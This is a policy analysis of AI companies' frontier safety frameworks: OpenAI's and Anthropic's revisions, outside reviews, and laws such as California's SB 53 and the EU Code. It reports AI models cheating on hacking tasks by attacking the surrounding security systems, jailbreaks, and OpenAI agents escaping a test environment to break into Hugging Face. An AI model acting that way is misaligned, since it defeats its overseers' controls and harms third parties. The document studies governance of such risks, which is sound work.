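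Some of the new safeguards did well in OpenAI's own tests. One test gave models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards off, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol.

OpenAI at first reserved Astra's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers. It warned customers that the new monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company that wanted only to appear safe could have rated Astra as High, as OpenAI had rated Sol, and avoided most of these restrictions and interruptions. But OpenAI had just suffered a public security failure, and its critics were already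 asking about the Critical threshold.

### Safeguards that Anthropic built

Anthropic faced a similar decision in May 2025. Under its policy at the time, it had to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show that the model was safely below a threshold. It could no longer show this for help with biological and chemical weapons, so it activated its ASL-3 protections, a package of stronger security and filters. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted at the time that Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger them.

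Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who worked on the policy, credits it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) with making Anthropic's models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help, in the areas its filters cover. Researchers gave priority to the filters largely because the policy created pressure to have them. Installing them required work from many teams with other priorities, and the filters annoyed some customers by blocking harmless requests. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have done all this without something very like the policy.

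This is one insider's judgment of what would have happened without the policy, and Karnofsky helped invent such policies. But Karnofsky was arguing for removing Anthropic's firmest commitments, which would have been easier to justify if the old policy had achieved nothing. In the same essay, Karnofsky is less positive about security, where the policy may have drawn attention toward protecting model weights and away from more ordinary precautions.

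Anthropic also disclosed lapses of its own in 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems reasonable, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

Anthropic's May 2025 revision is harder to judge. That month, the company activated ASL-3 and narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with the access and skill to steal a model. It reasoned that large-scale misuse by novices was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from a theft. That may be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just as it first had to meet it.

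### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* are nine months apart. The last column covers later changes, up to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Changes by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training until the required security is in place | Delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in others |
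| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own, and would admit the risk | Anthropic does not promise to meet its industry-wide recommendations alone | No change |
| Public account of risk | Summaries with each release | A risk report every three to six months | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something |
| Outside review | Yearly check on procedure | Adds reviews of risk reports, compulsory in some cases | An external trust can demand a review and must approve the reviewer |

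Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and no rival will soon have such a model. In the second, every rival with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither situation applies if even one careless competitor is close behind.

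The old promise had an exception in a footnote to version 2.2, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without comparable ones. Version 3.0 made that exception the general rule, although Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careless rivals pull ahead of a company that has paused, had not yet arisen.

### Why Anthropic gave it up

Karnofsky, who takes significant responsibility for the change, says Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years. Most people understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its models against state-backed thieves. He saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it just as severely.

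Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would not have helped, because some competitors would treat it as an opportunity. It might not have alarmed governments either, because being unable to show that a model is safe is far from proving that it is dangerous. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a well-funded randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

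Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it did not make sense for the company to make promises on its own "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky also worried about honesty. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have badly damaged Anthropic, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He does not think Anthropic made an unreasonable call. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* repeats the concern that such an incentive could mislead outsiders about the risk.

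This is a serious problem, but removing the penalty is not the only way to solve it. Any threshold with consequences tempts a company to report results below it, and other industries usually address this by having someone else take the measurement. Anthropic has moved slightly toward this, but it could have gone further and kept the penalty.

Critics also objected that people had relied on the promise. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, treated the revision as a question of trust for the same reason. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

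In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard their safety frameworks once these became inconvenient, because investors in very expensive training runs would not accept a loss of returns.

### The thresholds moved too

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was a threshold in its policy at the time. It added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one.

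Crossing the old threshold would not have forced a pause, though the timing looks bad. The threshold required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written argument that the company had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 on the same day as its judgment. Version 3.0 also has a lower threshold for models with enough access and autonomy to sabotage a company's work.

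Later versions of the policy weakened it in some ways and strengthened it in others. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The February version covered models that could "significantly help" a team of experts, while the May version requires a model that can stand in for a rare world-class specialist, which is harder to reach. But the May version also covers weapons capable of harm comparable to COVID-19, where the earlier version required far worse. In July, Anthropic also dropped its promise to show fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and now must show them to at least 200 employees.

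### Reviews from outside

METR has reviewed risk reports for Anthropic. An outside review gives the public an assessment from someone who has seen material that Anthropic leaves out of the published version. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and Anthropic can't stop them from publishing criticism, though they must keep confidential details private.

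The reviews have limits. They are required only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that an outside expert could not judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders normally decide whether a report meets both conditions, although since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also advises on the policy, has been able to demand a review. Whatever a reviewer concludes, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide what to release. METR has the expertise to find weak arguments, but it also has a stake in whether such policies succeed, because it worked with Karnofsky on the original idea in 2023 and advised on Anthropic's first policy.

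### Other revisions

OpenAI added its own clause about rivals in April 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguard requirements. It must first confirm what has happened, announce the change publicly and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that the company would still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

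OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's new approach, because it sets a minimum level and applies only after a rival has acted. But the minimum depends on the rival's protections, so if a competitor had almost none, OpenAI could cut its own substantially and still be ahead. There is no sign that OpenAI used the clause for Astra, and it could hardly have done so, since it knew of no earlier Critical model.

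The rest of that revision strengthened the framework in one way and weakened it in another. It was the first version to deal seriously with misaligned models inside the company. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI had ignored the 2023 version's promise to have independent third parties audit the test results. In the 2025 version, outside testing happens only when OpenAI decides that a model warrants it, which the paper considers weaker but more honest.

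Google DeepMind and Meta also revised their frameworks in April 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized both. Google DeepMind's grade fell slightly after its revision, while Meta's rose. These small changes are poor evidence that a company has weakened a promise, because the reviewers may also have changed their standards.

### Symbolic adoption or honest revision?

The filters at Anthropic and the restrictions on Astra are evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike the laggards in environmental programs, did not adopt their frameworks only for show. Frameworks adopted for show should have had no effect on what the companies built. Both measures took money or staff time, or tried customers' patience, and both came when a model reached or approached a threshold. xAI looks much more like the laggards, since it exempted a model from its own limit within a week.

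Karnofsky does not believe that a policy like Anthropic's would make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, the old pause commitment described something Anthropic was never going to do, and removing it made the policy more accurate. But Anthropic had already benefited from the commitment. SaferAI ranked its framework first, and METR credited it with a promise to halt development, both on the basis of version 2.2.

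Six months after Karnofsky's essay, OpenAI slowed down. The delay lasted weeks, and the breach at Hugging Face explains part of it, so it doesn't refute the claim that no company would accept a long pause. But it suggests that a halt clause can still work when the required safeguards take weeks to build. Anthropic faced requirements that might have taken years to meet. That makes the case for honest revision fairly strong on substance, though it would be stronger if Anthropic had let someone outside the company judge its thresholds.

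Recorded breaches are a poor way to compare companies, because a company that keeps nine of ten checkable promises looks worse than one that makes none. The Midas Project could catch xAI breaking a promise because xAI had published a number. xAI also said it "may" shut down a dangerous system, but that wording doesn't commit it to doing so. Anthropic's new safety goals are public, but the company describes them as targets, "not hard commitments", so it can now miss one without breaking its policy.

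## What changed when laws began to require frameworks?

So far, laws have changed what AI developers write in their frameworks more than which developers publish one. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier safety frameworks, and the European Union has similar rules. Most of the companies that these laws clearly cover already had a framework, and no company is known to have published its first one because of a law. But covered companies must now have a framework, so having one is little evidence of how careful a company is, and outsiders have to judge the company by what its framework contains.

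### What each law requires

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework and follow it. As Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains, the framework has to cover security for unreleased model weights and the company's own use of its models, among other things. Developers must also publish reports on their models, send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, and report serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

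Under SB 53, as under the Seoul commitments, each company decides for itself which abilities are too dangerous and which safeguards are good enough. But a company can now violate the law by failing to keep a promise in its framework.

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the EU's AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce severe risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Signatories promise to write a safety and security framework. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance in another way.

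In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It uses California's size limits and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also requires outside evaluation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank that runs to June 2026, shows how the four differ on some ways of checking what companies do:

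| Law | Outside evaluation | Time allowed to report an incident | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used any | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Required | Same as California | Yes |
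| EU Code of Practice | Required, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, mostly through a separate EU directive |

The American laws focus on catastrophes, which they define as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU rules also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

### Could Congress override the states?

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one, which is called preemption. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light federal law that would override state laws.

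The Federal Communications Commission also explored whether it could override state AI laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined 23 others in opposing the inquiry, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

None of this had removed the state laws by mid-November 2026. A comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was before Congress but had not passed (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The federal government's checks on new models remain voluntary. In June it set up a scheme for companies to give it access to models before release, and its testing center, CAISI, has such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

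### Which companies the laws reach

Outsiders cannot tell exactly which developers SB 53 covers, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used to train their models. CSIS relied on estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That is probably an undercount, since Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and so evidently expects to be covered. Epoch AI listed about fifteen more models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, enough to trigger the EU's strictest duties.

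The next table covers the twenty Seoul signatories, plus DeepSeek and Alibaba. All rows except the first two are informed guesses based on each company's size and business.

| Companies | California and New York | EU's strictest duties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, by its own account | Yes |
| Google, Meta | Probably | Probably |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba | Enough revenue, unclear computing power | Possibly |
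| IBM, NVIDIA, Samsung, Naver | Enough revenue, probably too little computing power | Possibly |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Probably not | Possibly |
| Cohere, Magic, G42, Inflection, MiniMax, 01.AI, Technology Innovation Institute | Probably not | Unclear |

California's thresholds therefore seem to exclude all six signatories that broke their Seoul promise, having published nothing like a framework by December 2025. SB 53 binds companies that mostly kept the promise, so it can do little to increase the number of developers that publish frameworks. The exclusion is defensible if the largest models are the most dangerous.

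The EU's Code has a different set of signatories. When the duties took effect in August 2025, the European Commission's list included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Signing the Code doesn't reliably indicate whether a company has a public framework. Meta refused to sign but has published two versions of its own framework, while Mistral signed and still had no public framework in June 2026. Mistral hasn't necessarily broken the Code, which requires signatories to give their full framework to the AI Office but to publish only a summary, and only where that helps limit the risks. The AI Office may therefore know a good deal about a company's plans that the public does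 not.

xAI comes closest to a company that published because of a law. Its finished framework came out in the month the EU's duties took effect, and its next version came out the day before SB 53 came into force. But xAI had promised a finished framework before either date. DeepSeek published its first framework in December 2026, though there is no sign that a foreign law prompted it. Chinese regulation or its own concerns are at least as likely.

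### What a compulsory framework tells outsiders

Publishing a framework can't distinguish careful companies from careless ones if a law requires both to publish. It can still be a useful sign of care in companies the law doesn't cover, such as DeepSeek.

To judge which covered companies are careful, outsiders can look for promises that the law doesn't require, such as a pause commitment. Suppose half of the covered companies are careful, and that 60% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones make a pause commitment. Then 75% of the companies that make the commitment are careful, compared with 33% of those that don't.

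Legal liability could also make a missing pause commitment weaker evidence of carelessness, because lawyers at careful companies, too, may advise against promising more than necessary. If the number of companies making the promise falls by half among both careful and careless companies, 75% of those that make it are still careful, but the careful share of those that don't rises from 33% to 44%.

### OpenAI's two documents

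Companies can limit that risk by writing two documents, a compliance framework for regulators and a voluntary one for everything else. OpenAI did this in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. The older Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

If companies put their weaker promises in the binding document, the law may enforce few of the promises that matter. OpenAI's clauses on cyberattacks are a good test, because its Astra model reached the top threshold for cyberattack capability.

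| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary, 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (compliance, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident |
| Top cyber threshold | "Critical" | "Tier 3", in nearly the same words |
| Development at that threshold | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | No halt rule, though development may continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
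| Release | Needs safeguards strong enough for the threshold | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |

The charge is right about the most demanding promise, which is to halt development. OpenAI's compliance framework implies that a model with unacceptable risks should not get approval for further development, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to stop work when a model reaches Tier 3. That commitment is only in the voluntary document, which SB 53 probably doesn't require OpenAI to follow. The binding framework also has no direct counterpart to the clause on safeguards against misaligned models inside the company, which was the basis of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. The Midas Project had claimed that OpenAI violated SB 53 in that case. OpenAI published its separate compliance framework less than four months later, though it may have planned it well before.

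In other ways the binding text is fuller. It adds harmful manipulation and a broader category of loss of control, although OpenAI calls most of its work on both exploratory. Its definition of severe harm starts at a far lower level, but OpenAI kept its old cyber and biological thresholds almost unchanged, so a model doesn't reach them any sooner.

The compliance framework also has deadlines that outsiders can check. OpenAI must publish important changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, and review the whole document at least once a year. Its commitment on outside help is weaker, since OpenAI says only that it "may" seek such help when assessing risks or safeguards.

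Anthropic has divided its policies in the same way, between a binding Frontier Compliance Framework and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Its binding document is also broader in one respect, because it includes cyberattacks in its capability tiers, while the voluntary policy in force at the time had no threshold for them. The laws seem to have pushed both companies to cover more dangers, but not to accept stricter limits on building models.

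### Enforcement so far

No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. The law's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. One likely reason is that SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The EU Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so the same event might have been reportable there.

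Bonta's office opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued OpenAI on 16 November under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The suit seeks civil penalties and a court order to make OpenAI change its practices.

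The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

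No court has ruled on these allegations. If the figure of 80 is right, the law as well as OpenAI deserves serious criticism. Investigators evidently still needed subpoenas to learn about the kind of event that a framework law should reveal.

The suit also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. If that argument succeeds, a company could face penalties for breaking a voluntary promise, even one that SB 53 does not cover. Companies would then get less protection from keeping their firmest promises out of the compliance framework. They might respond by keeping more of their promises or by making fewer.

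California is preparing for more cases. Bonta told reporters that his office was "beefing up" its expertise through an AI oversight program, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. In August, a few weeks after the breach, OpenAI asked for a stronger law, requesting that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

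### Should laws start from what companies already do?

Supporters of SB 53 argue that lawmakers know too little to write detailed safety rules. Rules written too early may be wrong and hard to remove, while waiting could leave the public exposed. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, calls for the approach in its title: companies design their own safety practices but must disclose the evidence, and public bodies have the power to check it. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls compulsory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

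There is also a political argument for modest laws, which may do more good if they pass than stricter laws that fail. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and it failed. The laws that passed were closer to what leading companies were already doing.

Opponents worry that such laws turn weak promises into a lasting standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law holds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to check them, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Hugging Face case fits this prediction fairly well, since OpenAI's own account and press coverage made the breach public before the state formally began investigating.

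Companies also helped shape the laws they now follow. CSIS notes that the same few developers advised lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic, and that lawmakers dropped outside evaluation from the California and New York bills in the face of industry opposition. SB 53 could be slow to improve. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that earlier drafts let the attorney general update the law's definitions, but under the final text a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

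Both sides are partly right. SB 53 sets a minimum, because a covered company could hardly omit biological weapons, as Cohere's 2025 framework did. But the minimum concerns which subjects a framework must address, and a company can still address them with words such as "may" and "as appropriate". The fear that this minimum will become permanent looks exaggerated so far, since Illinois went further within a year. The risk would be much more serious if Congress adopted a similar law and barred states from adding to it.

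### Outside audits

The main proposal for strengthening these laws is to have outsiders check the companies' work. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group that drafted the EU Code's measures for reducing technical risks, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework". The Code requires outside evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if it cannot find suitable experts. The second exception could be important because there are few qualified evaluators.

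California has begun to address that shortage. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that establish a system of independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A new bill, the Assure Act, would go further by placing outside safety auditors inside major AI companies, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

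Audits could make up for much of what SB 53 lacks, but only if auditors check the right things. Researchers found no detectable effect on emissions after Responsible Care began requiring audits of its members' management systems. An AI auditor who only confirmed that a company had a framework and a person in charge of it could be just as ineffective. To be useful, an auditor would need to rerun some of the dangerous-capability tests, see the incident records and report failures to someone with the power to act.

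Illinois may provide the first evidence, because its law already requires outside evaluation. The largest developers sell the same models in every state, so an evaluation for Illinois could cover the whole country. That would be good for safety if the evaluations work, but researchers would have few similar companies that the law doesn't cover to use as a comparison.
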